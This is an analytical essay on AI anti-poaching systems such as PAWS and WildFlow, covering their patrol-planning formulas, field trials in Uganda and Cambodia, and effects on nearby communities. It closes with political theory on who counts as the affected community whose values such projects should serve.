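# Whose values an AI project should serve when its designers and the affected community disagree: the case of conservation and poaching

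## AI against poaching and the people who live beside wildlife

Wildlife authorities and conservation organisations use artificial intelligence (AI) against poaching, the illegal hunting or taking of wildlife. Some systems forecast where hunters will set snares, and others detect people in photographs from automatic cameras and alert rangers. The people who design these systems may want something different from the people who live beside the animals. In *Envisioning Communities*, Bondi, Xu and colleagues (2021) describe a scenario in which a community sees nothing wrong in hunting elephants, but the designers of an AI system want to prevent poaching. They ask whether the project matches the community's values or the designers' more closely.

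They add two variants. In one, the community and the designers share a broad aim, such as public health, but disagree about which measure to put first. In the other, the community has no interest in the system at all. The elephant hunters are hypothetical and the scenario names no place, but one of the four, Lily Xu, has worked on software that predicts poaching in Ugandan parks.

Calling a hunt "poaching" slightly favours one side, because the law, rather than local opinion, determines which hunts count as poaching. Where the law protects elephants, a community that accepts elephant hunting disagrees with its government as well as with the designers.

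### Who builds the system and who lives with it

Queen Elizabeth National Park in western Uganda is a well-documented example of the parties involved. The designers are the researchers, engineers and funders who choose a system's goal and build it. *Generative AI Against Poaching* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a forecasting model built at Harvard, Cambridge and Columbia universities. The deployer, which would use such a model, is the Uganda Wildlife Authority, a state agency that gave the researchers its patrol records. Rangers made those records and would walk the patrol routes. About 160 rangers patrol the park from 49 posts, according to the environmental news service Mongabay (2024). The residents, who neither build nor use the system, include some 40,000 people in eleven towns inside the park and many more who farm around it.

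Much of the money comes from elsewhere. Mongabay (2025) describes a park that depends on tourism and charitable donations, where conservation organisations equip the rangers and pay for infrastructure. One of them, the Uganda Conservation Foundation, builds command centres with money from donors such as the European Union, and has connected the wildlife authority with British and American military trainers.

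The effects fall on people nearby. A teacher in Katwe, one of the eleven towns, told Mongabay that women who collect firewood in the park face arrest, and that one elderly woman spent six weeks in custody while her relatives looked for the money to pay her fine. In the hill town of Kitabu, 63 pupils at a school founded by former poachers have no father, and members of the group say that rangers shot most of the men. The authority did not answer Mongabay's requests for comment. Michael Keigwin, who founded the Uganda Conservation Foundation, denies that it has a shoot-to-kill policy. Rangers die too. The authority's figures show that seventeen died in the line of duty between 2002 and 2012. If a system gets patrols to the right place more often, armed rangers will meet hunters more often, at least until the hunters learn to stay away.

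### What poaching covers

People hunt illegally for food or to sell meat nearby. They kill elephants and rhinos to supply buyers in other countries. They also kill animals that have harmed them or their livestock.

Most poaching in Uganda is for meat. Travers, Roe and colleagues (2016) estimate in *Nature's stewards* that more than 40% of households next to Queen Elizabeth and Murchison Falls national parks took part in illegal hunting within a year, mostly for meat to eat or sell locally. A single hippo yields hundreds of kilograms of meat, in a district where economic output per person is about $44 a month, according to Mongabay. The Independent (Uganda) reports that people around Murchison Falls turn to the park when their crops fail.

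Poverty explains less than one might expect, though. Travers, Archer and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding complex drivers of wildlife crime to design effective conservation interventions*, found that better-off households were more likely to take part in certain wildlife crimes, especially illegal hunting. Households that had suffered from wild animals and those that received nothing from the parks' tourism revenue were also more likely to take part. Custom matters too. Banyaruguru hunters on one side of Queen Elizabeth National Park make offerings to a hunting deity before they set out. The development research institute IIED lists subsistence, commerce, tradition and a sense of injustice among the drivers of wildlife crime in Uganda.

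The international trade has far more money behind it. Poachers killed about 100,000 African elephants for ivory between 2010 and 2012, a figure Kong and colleagues cite. In South Africa alone, poachers killed 420 rhinos in 2024, according to an International Rhino Foundation estimate reported by ADF Magazine. Elephant poaching has fallen far since its 2012 peak, according to Geographical's *The free technology platform transforming conservation worldwide* (2026), and rangers in Queen Elizabeth now very rarely find a poached elephant.

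This difference matters to the case for anti-poaching AI. Kong and colleagues open with ivory and the roughly 8.5 million pangolins that the illegal trade took from West and Central Africa between 2014 and 2021, but they train their model on records from the two Ugandan parks where most hunters are after meat. This does not make the aim misplaced, because a snare set for an antelope can catch an endangered animal. Travers and colleagues judged in 2016 that these accidental kills were rare but significant in total. Still, a patrol in these parks is more likely to meet someone who lives nearby and hunts with a spear than a gunman working for a trafficker.

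### How hunters became poachers

Some of the hunting that rangers now police was an ordinary livelihood before governments outlawed it. Kenya's colonial government at first protected game largely for European and American trophy hunters, who brought in revenue. It treated Africans who hunted without a licence as poachers. In the late 1940s it turned to national parks on the American model, with tourists as the new source of income.

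The Waata, hunter-gatherers who killed elephants with longbows and poisoned arrows, lived in what became Tsavo National Park in southern Kenya. Ngure (1995), in *People-Elephant Conflict Management in Tsavo, Kenya*, notes that the hunting rules of the 1920s outlawed their way of life. In 1933 a land commission classed all sparsely occupied country as government land and allocated none of it to the Waata, whom it expected to merge with their neighbours. The park followed in 1948. According to Greenwood's *From legendary hunters to elephant keepers*, an account on the website of the International Fund for Animal Welfare, the government then moved the Waata to a reserve, banned them from hunting, and in 1956 and 1957 hunted them down as criminals. Many failed at farming in a dry country and took to charcoal burning or the illegal ivory trade. In the 1962 census they identified themselves as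 members of neighbouring groups for fear of persecution.

The Waata probably hunted for both food and trade long before the park existed. Barisa Hiyesa Thise, a Waata elder, told Greenwood that his people had hunted only for food, but Greenwood also mentions that they traded ivory for goods. Ngure records that they once owed a tusk from every elephant to the chief of the Orma, herders who had conquered them. Whether they hunted for food or trade, the Waata lost their livelihood. This history doesn't show what they want now. Thise chairs a wildlife conservancy beside Tsavo and hopes for income from tourism.

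Queen Elizabeth National Park has a similar past, though the main loss there was grazing land. The council of the Tooro Kingdom rejected British officials' plan for the park, but the officials established it anyway in 1952. In *Understanding Conservation Conflicts in Uganda*, Akampurira (2023) studies how the Basongora, the cattle herders displaced by the park, remember their dispossession. They recall resistance and heroism as well as victimhood.

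### Crop damage and shared revenue

Human-wildlife conflict is the harm that wild animals do to people, crops or livestock, together with what people do in response. For many residents it is more pressing than poaching. Ngure surveyed 91 randomly selected households near Tsavo in 1990 and 1991 and found that elephant damage had affected three quarters of them in 1991. In one three-month growing season, 858 families counted 4,036 elephant visits and lost crops worth about $65,000, or about $76 a family on average, though a few lost their whole harvest. In 83% of households, someone guarded the fields at night. Elephants killed three people who were defending their crops in 1991, and had apparently killed only three people in the area in the previous sixty years.

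Those figures are thirty-five years old, but the problem continues. Greenwood describes elephants still damaging the crops of Waata farmers who are already short of food. Around Queen Elizabeth, Basongora herders poisoned a pride of lions in retaliation for an attack on their cattle. *The politics of mourning in conservation conflicts*, which examines a lion poisoning in the same park, reports that three lions died, not the alleged eleven, and observes that people around protected areas often feel that their lives count for less than those of animals.

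Governments have tried to compensate people for these losses. Kenya ran a compensation scheme for twelve years but abandoned it in 1989 amid allegations of corruption, when fewer than 5% of affected farmers had received anything. Its successor spent part of Tsavo's revenue on community projects, which Ngure saw as flawed because farmers lose crops individually while the revenue goes to the community. Ugandan law requires parks to give 20% of their entrance fees to neighbouring districts. In 2024, after a two-year delay, the wildlife authority paid just over $400,000 to the twelve districts around Queen Elizabeth. A local beekeeper who supports conservation complained to Mongabay that the money disappears between the district and the subcounty.

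Farmers and conservationists sometimes want the same thing. Ngure attributes part of the crop damage at Tsavo to earlier poaching in the park's interior, which left elephants concentrated near settlements. Farmers whose crops are damaged this way have their own reason to want ivory poachers gone. In a 2016 briefing, Travers and colleagues found that local people and wildlife officials both identified reducing human-wildlife conflict as a promising way to reduce illegal hunting.

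### The tools in 2026

Patrol-prediction software estimates where poaching is likely so that rangers know where to go. One such system was piloted in Africa and then deployed, according to *The Hardness of Achieving Impact in AI for Social Impact Research* (2025). Camera traps, which photograph whatever passes, now work with image-recognition models. One example, TrailGuard AI, recognises tigers and people inside the camera itself and sends a notification about 30 seconds after the camera is triggered (Fergus, *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure*, 2026). Kruger National Park in South Africa has begun a drone survey of a million hectares, in which AI models will count more than fifty species (SAnews, *Kruger National Park embarks on ecological aerial survey using UAVs and AI*, 2026). Rangers in Kenya's Maasai Mara reserve fly three drones, one with a thermal camera for night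 work, and can follow a fleeing suspect from the air (Xinhua, *Drones, cameras sharpen wildlife protection in Kenya's Maasai Mara*, 2026). Some 2,000 animals wear South African collars that detect abnormal behaviour. *South African AI Collars Now on 2,000 Animals as Rhino Poaching Falls* (Whitehead, 2026) also reports a 16% fall in rhino poaching, but this does not show that the collars caused it. In Cambodia, researchers use microphones and AI alongside camera traps to detect gibbons, which move too high and too fast for the cameras (AFP, *Secret cameras, mics and AI reveal rare Cambodia wildlife*, 2026).

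Much of this equipment can serve residents as well as rangers. The Mara's drones also help guide elephants out of villages, and a safari company owner profiled in Daily Maverick (2026) has used drones to chase lions away from Maasai cattle enclosures. Eco News' *Rangers reimagine AI in wildlife monitoring* (2026) describes how the Warddeken rangers of West Arnhem, in northern Australia, use AI in their own wildlife monitoring. But Fergus, who builds camera-alert software himself, warns that a system that alerts rangers to a poacher may also alert them to a resident collecting firewood. allAfrica's *AI in Nature Conservation* (2026) adds that people who find such monitoring intrusive may turn against conservation and sabotage the devices.

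### Three questions to keep apart

The elephant-hunting scenario combines three questions: whether the community and the designers really have different values, whose values should count if they do, and what should then happen to the project.

Designers and residents may disagree about a park but still both want its wildlife to survive. People in Katwe dispute the park's boundary and resent its rules. Yet Rajabu Juma, a town elder, says that his great-grandfathers kept the animals safe and that nobody could hunt them even before the park existed. Mongabay also found that most people in the enclave towns were adamant that the wildlife should survive. Designers who heard only the hostility to patrols could mistake a dispute over land and treatment for indifference to lions.

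Even if a community accepts the killing of elephants, it is still an open question whose values the project should serve. Some of the hunters' neighbours may disagree with them, and people elsewhere care whether elephants survive. Bondi and colleagues side with the affected community because they hold that a project does good only if it expands people's real opportunities to live in ways they have reason to value.

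Someone who agrees with them still has to decide what to do with the software. The designers could abandon it, use the same cameras and drones to watch for elephants in the maize, or let residents choose what sets off an alert and who receives it. None of these options would change the hunting ban, which only the government can do.

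## How values are built into an anti-poaching system

The Protection Assistant for Wildlife Security (PAWS) estimates where hunters are likely to set snares and plans patrols to find them. Milind Tambe, a computer scientist at Harvard, has led its development since 2014. *Stay Ahead of Poachers* (Xu, Gholami and colleagues, 2019) describes the system from the raw data to the field tests. Five of the paper's fourteen authors worked for the Uganda Wildlife Authority, and the others for universities and conservation organisations. The first author, Lily Xu, later helped write the elephant-hunting scenario.

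### From patrol records to patrol routes

PAWS uses data that rangers collect on patrol. They carry GPS trackers and log the animals and people they see, along with campsites, cut trees, snares, cartridges and carcasses. The entries go into SMART, a database that conservation organisations built for managing parks. The researchers divide each park into one-kilometre squares and the years into three-month periods. They label a square 1 for a period if rangers saw signs of poaching there, and 0 if they did not. The model also receives each square's slope, animal density and distance from rivers, roads, villages and patrol posts, among other facts. It includes how far rangers walked in the square during the previous period, since recent patrols may keep hunters away.

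A machine-learning model then estimates the chance that rangers will find poaching in a square if they patrol it for a given distance. A record of no poaching may mean that nobody hunted there or that the rangers missed a well-hidden snare. So the researchers train ten or twenty versions of the model, and for each version they discard the records of no poaching from squares where rangers walked less than a certain distance. They keep every record of poaching, because finding a snare proves that someone set it. The combined model also estimates how uncertain each prediction is. In tests on past records, the researchers measured how often it ranked a random square with recorded poaching above a random square without any, which guessing would do 50% of the time. The model did so about 70% of the time in Murchison Falls, 72% in Queen Elizabeth and 78% in Srepok Wildlife Sanctuary in Cambodia.

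Next comes the patrol plan. PAWS treats patrolling as a game between a "defender", the rangers, and an "adversary" in each square who may set snares. The approach extends earlier models for scheduling security patrols, including one that protects American ports. The rangers earn one point for every attack they thwart by finding the snares, and the planner looks for the patrols with the highest expected score:

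U(x) = Σᵥ P(oᵥ | aᵥ) × P(aᵥ)

- U(x) is the rangers' expected score under the patrol plan x, which sets how much effort each square receives.
- v is one square, and Σᵥ means that the planner adds up the results for all squares.
- aᵥ is the event that a hunter sets snares in square v, and P(aᵥ) is its probability.
- oᵥ is the event that rangers detect them, so P(oᵥ | aᵥ) is the chance of detection if there are snares to detect.

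Both probabilities depend on x, because a longer patrol finds more and may also deter hunters. Xu and colleagues then add a penalty for uncertainty. If gᵥ is the predicted chance of a find and νᵥ is the model's uncertainty on a scale from 0 to 1, the square's score is gᵥ(1 − βνᵥ). The number β, also between 0 and 1, sets how cautious the plan is. The researchers report that this caution increases snare detection by 30% on average. They got that figure by scoring computer-generated plans with the same cautious formula, and rangers did not carry out those plans.

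The last step turns the plan into routes. Each patrol has to start and end at a patrol post, move between neighbouring squares and fit into the time available. But rangers in Srepok rarely kept to a single path. They followed clues such as trampled grass and often camped out for several days, according to Mongabay's *Where to patrol next* (2020). The researchers concluded that prescribing an exact path was unrealistic and began to take campsites with running water into account. They offered park managers the risk map first, while the route advice was still unfinished. The map rates each square as high, medium or low risk, according to Harvard SEAS's *Outsmarting poachers* (2019).

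### The field tests in Uganda and Cambodia

In the first test, rangers in Queen Elizabeth National Park spent a month in two areas that they had seldom visited but the model rated as hotspots. Xu and colleagues call the result inconclusive because the test had no control group. In a second, eight-month test, rangers visited 27 areas with either a high or a low rating. The results were consistent with the model's ratings, but only 9% of the areas had a high rating. *AI for Social Impact* (2020) summarises both tests.

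The tests of 2017 to 2019 were better because the researchers chose areas that rangers had seldom patrolled, so the model could not succeed by repeating old patrol patterns, and did not tell the rangers how each area was rated. The table gives the number of squares rangers patrolled, the number where they found poaching, and the distance they covered.

| Trial | High risk | Medium risk | Low risk |
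|---|---|---|---|
| Murchison Falls, Nov–Dec 2017 | 6 of 18 (72 km) | 5 of 21 (32 km) | 2 of 10 (13 km) |
| Murchison Falls, Jan–Mar 2018 | 17 of 36 (197 km) | 7 of 34 (83 km) | 1 of 13 (45 km) |
| Srepok, Dec 2018–Jan 2019 | 14 of 42 (104 km) | 5 of 40 (111 km) | 0 of 36 (84 km) |
| Srepok, Feb–Mar 2019 | 7 of 22 (72 km) | 2 of 25 (70 km) | none |

The differences between the risk groups are statistically significant in both parks. But in Murchison Falls, rangers walked much further in the high-risk squares, which made them more likely to find snares there. For every 100 kilometres walked in each risk group, they found poaching in about nine high-risk squares, ten medium-risk squares and five low-risk squares. By that measure, the model distinguished low-risk squares from the rest, but not high-risk squares from medium-risk ones. Xu and colleagues counted by square because the model makes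 its predictions by square, and they took the extra walking as a sign that rangers' intuition agreed with the model. The Cambodian result is more reliable because rangers there put similar effort into all three groups.

In the first month at Srepok, rangers also removed more than a thousand snares, compared with the usual two or three hundred. It is hard to know how much of the increase was due to PAWS, because the sanctuary had more than doubled its ranger force since 2016, and Xu and colleagues warn against comparing a test with historical averages. All of these tests measured what rangers found, not whether wildlife recovered, how many people rangers arrested, or what happened to anyone's crops.

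### PAWS and its successors in 2026

In *SMART Technology Transforms Conservation*, the Wildlife Conservation Society announced a test version of the predictions as part of SMART 7 in 2021. Two newer models have since come out of Harvard. *Robust Optimization with Diffusion Models for Green Security* (2025) presents a patrol planner that allows for forecast errors by preparing for the worst case close to the forecast. Its forecasts had about 4% less error than those of a simple linear model.

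The other is WildFlow, a forecasting model that Kong and colleagues trained on the Ugandan records. It estimates separately whether hunters were present and whether rangers would have noticed. The model scored 0.41 in Murchison Falls, against 0.38 for the best competing model, and 0.21 in Queen Elizabeth, against 0.19, on a measure that is higher when the few squares with recorded poaching are ranked near the top. The researchers plan pilots in Murchison Falls and in Cross River National Park in Nigeria, this time with similar patrol effort in every risk group. They will add the model to SMART only if the pilots succeed.

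SMART may be gone by then, because it is merging with EarthRanger, a platform that shows the positions of rangers, vehicles and collared animals in real time, and the combined product will replace it. In March 2026 the developers had not announced a release date but expected the rollout to begin before the end of the year, according to Mongabay's *Flagship conservation platforms SMART and EarthRanger join forces in new tech partnership* (2026). SMART was then in use at 1,200 sites, but a park can use the database without using predictions to plan its patrols. In *Predictive patrols*, a piece about the Kenyan landscape where the Waata once hunted, the Tsavo Trust discusses the method as something it could adopt.

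### What earns a point

The formula awards one point for each thwarted attack, regardless of the animal or the hunter. Finding a snare set for an elephant scores the same as finding one set for a bush pig, whether the meat would have gone to a trader or to the hunter's children. Rangers arrest any poacher they meet, but arrests don't change the score. A route also loses no points for taking armed rangers past the place where women collect firewood.

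The formula also rewards finding snares over preventing them. If patrols frightened every hunter away, P(aᵥ) and the score would fall to zero everywhere, though most people on either side would probably call that a success for the rangers. Emogor (2025), in *How can we … use machine learning to enhance anti-poaching measures?*, wants patrols to deter hunting before it happens, partly because arrests burden families emotionally and financially. He is an ecologist who grew up beside Cross River National Park and helped to develop WildFlow, so designers and residents are not always separate groups.

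His project also aims to estimate how much meat and income hunters would lose if patrols worked better. He has given 120 hand-held GPS units to hunters in Nigeria, who carry them on their trips to record where they go and what they catch. He intends to give the estimates to policymakers, but the planner's score would still not include the hunters' loss.

### What counts as an offence

The researchers follow the law in sorting rangers' observations into poaching and everything else. They then mark each square 1 if rangers recorded signs of poaching there and 0 if they didn't. A rifle cartridge and a wire noose both produce a 1, while an elephant in a maize field does not, even if a ranger records it.

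Parks choose what data to collect and could choose differently. SMART has a reporting tool that villagers can use to record human-wildlife conflict, and in Belize the PAWS team showed park staff how to narrow the predictions to one offence, such as illegal logging.

The park boundary looks like a plain fact, but it is another input that residents may dispute. Charles Oyaka, a 20-year-old from a village next to Murchison Falls, says that rangers arrested and beat him in December 2025 while he was grazing cattle on his family's land. The rangers said he had entered the park. His father says the court released him for lack of evidence (Oluka, Schramski and Ngwenya, 2026, *The tech inside Uganda's militarised conservation state*). If a ranger logs such an arrest as illegal grazing, the database stores the coordinates of an offence based on only the rangers' side of a land dispute.

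### Records of where rangers went

Patrol records show poaching only where rangers looked for it. Suppose two valleys have the same amount of snaring, and a single patrol has a 20% chance of finding a snare in either one. If rangers visit the first valley five times and the second once, the chance of at least one find is 67% in the first (1 − 0.8⁵) and 20% in the second, so the records will usually show more poaching in the first. A model that didn't correct for the number of patrols would send more rangers to the first valley, and they would find more snares there.

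The real records have gaps of this kind. Rangers had never patrolled many parts of the three parks that Xu and colleagues studied. They rarely went to the south-east of Murchison Falls, which has few large mammals and few patrol posts, and the model's predictions are least certain there. The caution setting β then steers patrols away from uncertain squares, so the gap may persist. Xu and colleagues suggest sending some patrols to the most uncertain squares instead.

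PAWS can send rangers to places they have rarely patrolled. It rated the north-west of Murchison Falls as low risk although rangers had patrolled it heavily, and the field tests took place in seldom-visited areas so that they would not just repeat past patrols. WildFlow's separate estimate of detection also helps correct for uneven patrolling. Even so, Kong and colleagues built their dataset around the squares with the most recorded poaching, and their model performs better near patrol posts, possibly because rangers visit those squares more often and more thoroughly.

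Such statistical corrections can account for snares that rangers missed, but not for events that nobody was recording, such as crop raids outside the park. Designers need another source for those events. *A Wrinkle in Space-Time* (Dilkina, 2026) used participatory mapping, in which people mark places on a map from their own knowledge, to study the trade in pangolin scales in Cameroon. The model identified likely trafficking hotspots missing from existing records, and food insecurity helped to distinguish one stage of the trade from another. The stated purpose was still to better target measures such as enforcement. People who contribute local knowledge to a map have no guarantee that anyone will use it for their aims.

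### Patrols are the only remedy on offer

The 2025 planner produces a list of numbers, x₁, x₂, …, x_K, that give the amount of patrol effort, such as hours, for each square. It explicitly requires that no number be negative and that the total not exceed a budget B. PAWS uses different equations but also produces a set of patrols.

The planner cannot recommend that the authority compensate a farmer, put up a fence or pay for another source of meat, because none of these is a possible value of x. Adding crop damage to the objective would not change this. The planner would then assign rangers to guard the fields, even if a fence would protect the crops better for less money.

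A patrol planner gives a manager precise answers about patrols but none about fences, so the manager may well spend the money on patrols. A wildlife authority can still compare the two by other means, and Kong and colleagues mention that forecasts could inform conservation measures besides patrols.

### Who sees the output

Kong and colleagues leave their maps of predicted poaching out of the paper for security reasons. This is sensible, since a hunter could use the maps to avoid patrols. But without them, a villager cannot find out that the model rates the land behind her house as high risk, or object that the rating is wrong.

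At Murchison Falls in Uganda, EarthRanger combines live data from animal collars, drones, camera traps and rangers' phones in a command centre, which sends them to the headquarters of the state wildlife authority. Oluka and colleagues report that the authority now treats EarthRanger as its main tool. Rangers present its coordinates in court, and the authority's head of prosecutions says more than 80% of these cases succeed. The authority also shares intelligence with the army. Rosaleen Duffy, a professor at the University of Sheffield, warns that security forces could use such data to track ordinary people. The authority replies that its drones stay over the parks and that only criminals need worry, though its head of law enforcement concedes that it has not yet done enough to explain the technology to residents. In India's Corbett Tiger Reserve, forest staff have already used wildlife cameras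 to watch local women.

Managers can also use SMART to measure each ranger's performance, according to AWF's *How the science of tracking secures Africa’s wildlife and their habitats*. If managers judge rangers by the snares they find and the arrests they make, rangers have a reason to look for snares and people to arrest.

This secrecy is not technically necessary. SMART lets administrators set permissions for each category of data, so a park could hide the poaching forecast and still show farmers a map of crop raids.

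### Two areas and one weight

A single number can determine where rangers patrol. In an invented example, they have time to patrol only one of two areas. In area A they would find 4 snares and prevent 1 crop raid, and in area B they would find 2 snares and prevent 6 raids. If preventing one raid is worth as much as finding w snares, area A scores 4 + w and area B scores 2 + 6w. The scores are equal when w is 0.4, and B scores higher whenever w is above that.

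PAWS gives no points for preventing raids, which is equivalent to setting w at zero, so it would rank A above B by 4 to 2. Someone who thinks a raid matters half as much as a snare would choose B by 5 to 4.5. People can accept the same data and algorithm and still disagree about w, so a better forecast would not settle the dispute.

Facts still affect how much the dispute matters. If patrols in B prevented only 2 raids, B would be better only for someone who counted a raid as worse than two snares. A designer and a farmer who disagreed about w might then both choose A.

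The sum also treats each snare removed as a gain for everybody, but it may be a loss for a household that eats the meat. If the household counts each removal as minus one, A scores −4 + w, B scores −2 + 6w, and no patrol at all scores zero. It would then welcome rangers in B if preventing a raid were worth more than a third of a snare to it, but in A only if preventing a raid were worth more than four snares.

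Part of the conflict comes from considering so few remedies. If the authority could stop all six raids by fencing the fields beside B, the rangers could patrol A instead, for a total of 4 + 7w, which beats patrolling B at any w of zero or more. The example ignores the cost of the fence, but people who disagree about w could agree to build it.

Designers can ask people what w should be, and researchers have already surveyed residents around the same Ugandan parks about ways to reduce illegal hunting. But a single w would still average the answers of a farmer who loses maize and a neighbour who sells bushmeat.

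### AI that keeps elephants off farms

A system designed for farmers can use much of the same equipment. Researchers at Stirling University and the Dutch company Hack the Planet built a camera that recognises animals and sends an alert by satellite to rangers or villagers. In a pilot in Gabon, the cameras took more than 800 photographs in 72 days, according to the World Economic Forum (2023). In Thailand, conservationists use EarthRanger to track elephants and reduce conflict with people. The software can send a text message when a collared animal crosses a line on the map. Whoever sets up the system decides whether that line runs around a field and who receives the message.

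The aim changes. The system has to detect an elephant near a field, its user is the farmer, and it succeeds if the harvest survives. The consequences of mistakes change too. Let p be the chance that an elephant is coming, L the farmer's loss if it arrives without warning, and C the loss from a false alarm. If a warning saves the crop, it is worth sending whenever p × L is greater than C. If a false alarm loses the farmer a night's sleep, and the harvest is worth fifty times that, the system should send a warning at any chance above 2%. A ranger team that has to drive for an hour to answer each alarm would want a much higher threshold. Most of the households that Ngure surveyed around Tsavo already guarded their fields at night, so a reliable warning might let them sleep more.

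Such a system also has values built into it. Its design assumes that the elephants will stay and that farmers will keep guarding their crops, with better information. A farmer who wants compensation or wants the elephant shot gets neither. Still, unlike a patrol planner, it first benefits the people who are harmed by living beside elephants.

### The neutral-tool argument

Designers may reply that they only supply a tool and that the deployer sets the goal. A wildlife authority acts under laws that a parliament passed, and it is accountable for what its rangers do. A programmer at Harvard who quietly made crop raids count for more than snares would also be imposing values on Uganda.

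Good evidence supports this reply. In SMART's account of the PAWS team's visit to a reserve in Belize, Xu described the system as giving rangers and managers extra insight "to augment their expertise". The reserve's staff had already adapted the database to their own needs. In Srepok, the park manager set some of the criteria for choosing the test areas. Nobody has to follow a risk map, and an authority could use one to decide where to fund a livestock project.

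The argument is therefore fairly strong for the forecast but weaker for the patrol planner. A deployer can use the software's settings to change what counts as an offence and who sees the results, but cannot change the one-point payoff in PAWS without rewriting the program. The code is public, so an authority with good programmers could make that change. But many organisations depend on a dedicated analyst just to run SMART, and some lack the staff to turn its data into decisions, as Mongabay found.

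The 2025 planner is closer to neutral, because it leaves the defender's goal open and suggests the number of animals in the park only as an example. An authority could add to the goal w times the number of raids that each patrol plan prevents, if someone had counted the raids. The planner still couldn't include compensation, because its plans consist of patrol hours whatever the goal.

Designers also choose their partners. Kong and colleagues will run their pilots with the two government agencies that police the parks, and they know what those agencies will do with a forecast. That makes it hard for them to claim that they had no part in choosing the goal, although it does not make them responsible for how a ranger treats a man with a spear.

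Designers could, with some work, make all of these choices adjustable. The Uganda Wildlife Authority would then set w instead of a research group in Massachusetts, and it might also choose zero. Farmers beside the park would have a say only if the authority gave them one.

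## Who the affected community is and who speaks for it

A wildlife authority that wanted to give farmers a say over its patrols would have to decide which farmers to ask, and whether to ask the hunters, herders and firewood collectors too. It could not settle this by a vote, because someone would first have to decide who could vote. Political theorists call this the boundary problem, a name that *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion* (Abizadeh, 2008) credits to Frederick Whelan.

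The affected community of an AI system is the people whose lives it changes, whether or not they use it. Who belongs to it depends on whether one counts the people who live near the park, those whose interests are at stake, or those the system helps rangers coerce.

### Neighbours, interests and coercion

Living nearby is the easiest test of who belongs to the affected community, because applying it takes only a map. But Goodin (2024) argues in *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination* that proximity is only a proxy for how often, in how many ways, how deeply and how certainly people's lives interact. Around a national park it is still a fairly good proxy, because elephants and foot patrols don't travel far. However, it leaves out a herder who brings cattle to the park's edge only in the dry season, and it includes a shopkeeper in an enclave town who may never notice that the patrol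 routes have changed.

The second test comes from the all-affected principle, which gives everyone affected by a decision some influence over it. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, trace the idea to a maxim of Roman law and its modern form to the political scientist Robert Dahl. Lagerspetz (2015), in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, gives a more exact version, in which competent adults should have an equal right to take part if, and only if, the decision is likely to affect their interests significantly. He adds that only harms should count, and that merely disliking how other people live is not a harm of the relevant kind. Whether a foreigner's wish to save elephants counts depends on what claims distant people have, and those claims bear on when anyone may override a refusal.

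Abizadeh relies on coercion instead, arguing that a democratic state must justify its use of force to everyone it coerces, including foreigners at its borders. Coercion can be an act, such as a ranger seizing a hunter's spear, or a threat, such as a law that punishes hunting with prison. The threat applies to every adult who might enter the park, including those no ranger ever stops. Abizadeh also requires that people actually take part in the process that justifies the coercion. A designer could not justify the patrols by reasoning that residents would accept them if they understood the extinction figures.

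### Why the list depends on the decision

Robert Goodin, a political philosopher, gave the interests test its best-known formulation in a 2007 article, *Enfranchising All-Affected Interests*. He started from the difficulty that if only people whose situation actually changes have a right to take part in a decision, nobody can list the participants until the decision has been made. Lagerspetz illustrates this with two people and two options, and the same problem can arise in a park. Suppose an authority can pay for either more patrols or a fence around some fields. Patrols would change the hunters' lives but not the farmers', while a fence would do the reverse. The farmers would lose their right to take part as soon as the authority chose patrols, even though that choice denied them a fence.

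Goodin's solution was to include everyone whom any possible decision might affect. The money for the fence could instead pay for a clinic in Kampala or a school in Peru, so people there would get a vote too. Goodin accepted that this would give "virtually everyone a vote on virtually everything virtually everywhere in the world". He admitted that this was impractical and suggested looking for the nearest workable arrangement.

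Lagerspetz objects that the principle can no longer draw boundaries, which is what people wanted it for. Ruling out a world vote on a Ugandan park does not show that a national electorate is better than one limited to the towns inside the park, because the reasons against a world vote may also be reasons against a national one.

Goodin and Lagerspetz also disagree about whether including too many people does harm. Goodin thought it does not, because people with nothing at stake would vote at random and cancel each other out. Lagerspetz replies that outsiders often vote on prejudice or trivial interests. A small bias among many outsiders can decide the vote. If a thousand residents all oppose a park rule, and 50.1% of a million outsiders support it, the rule passes by 501,000 votes to 500,000. Even if the outsiders voted at random, the residents would lose about one time in six.

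*The All-Affected Principle Reconsidered* (Hultin Rosenberg, 2020) offers a narrower version, which includes everyone who would feel the foreseeable consequences of decisions that a state has the legal authority and capacity to take. The paper is about states, but the idea also applies well to a wildlife authority, which can choose between patrols, fences and livestock projects but cannot build schools abroad. Hunters and farmers therefore both count, whichever option the authority chooses.

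Designers can unintentionally exclude people from the affected community by considering too few remedies. If they define the decision as where to send patrols, for example, they exclude a farmer who needs a fence before consulting her.

### The tests applied to a patrol planner

The table applies the tests to patrol-planning software in a park like Queen Elizabeth. The people in it are invented, but most resemble people who live or work around the Ugandan parks.

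| Person | Lives nearby | Interests at stake | Coerced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunter from the next village | Yes | Meat, income, liberty | Yes |
| Woman who collects firewood in the park | Yes | Fuel, safety, liberty | Yes, where rangers arrest collectors |
| Farmer who never enters the park | Yes | Crops that patrols or a fence could protect | Only by the threat of arrest |
| Herder who comes in the dry season | No | Grazing | Yes |
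| Bushmeat seller in a distant town | No | Income | Not by the patrols |
| Gunman hired by an ivory trafficker | No | Income, liberty | Yes |
| Ranger at a patrol post | Yes | Safety, workload | No, but under orders |

The proximity test leaves out the herder, who may have more to lose than anyone. The coercion test leaves out the bushmeat seller and gives the farmer only a weak claim, although crop damage is the main complaint of many people who live beside parks. The interests test includes everybody in the table, so it is little help in deciding whose claim is strongest.

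Two of the tests seem to give the gunman a say, which is an awkward result. *Who Should Decide?* (Valentini 2024) explains why being affected or coerced need not entitle someone to a say. A person's choice of spouse deeply affects the suitors she rejects, but they get no vote on it. The police may keep an intruder out of a flat without asking for his consent to the rules. Valentini separates who should decide from whose interests the decision-makers should consider, and thinks that being affected matters more to the second question. An authority must treat the gunman lawfully, but it does not have to give him a say in planning the patrols.

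The same reasoning doesn't extend to every hunter, because the example of the flat depends on nobody disputing who owns it. The Waata and the Basongora lost the use of land that became national parks, and some families still disagree with rangers about where a park begins. Treating these people as intruders decides the dispute against them in advance. Even here, Valentini doubts that people who are coerced must always have a say, since someone who takes part and is outvoted still has to obey. She concedes that taking part can express people's equal status and give them a sense that the rules are theirs. Both matter a good deal where residents distrust the rangers.

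The most useful approach for a designer is to search widely for affected people with the interests test, then give the most weight to those who face arrest, violence or the loss of their livelihood. Fung and Gray note that influence can take weaker forms than a vote, such as a right to speak or a requirement that officials review how a decision affects someone. They also describe a modest use of the all-affected principle as a tripwire, which means that somebody should investigate when a decision harms people who have no influence over it. In India's Corbett Tiger Reserve, it took a social scientist to investigate such harm.

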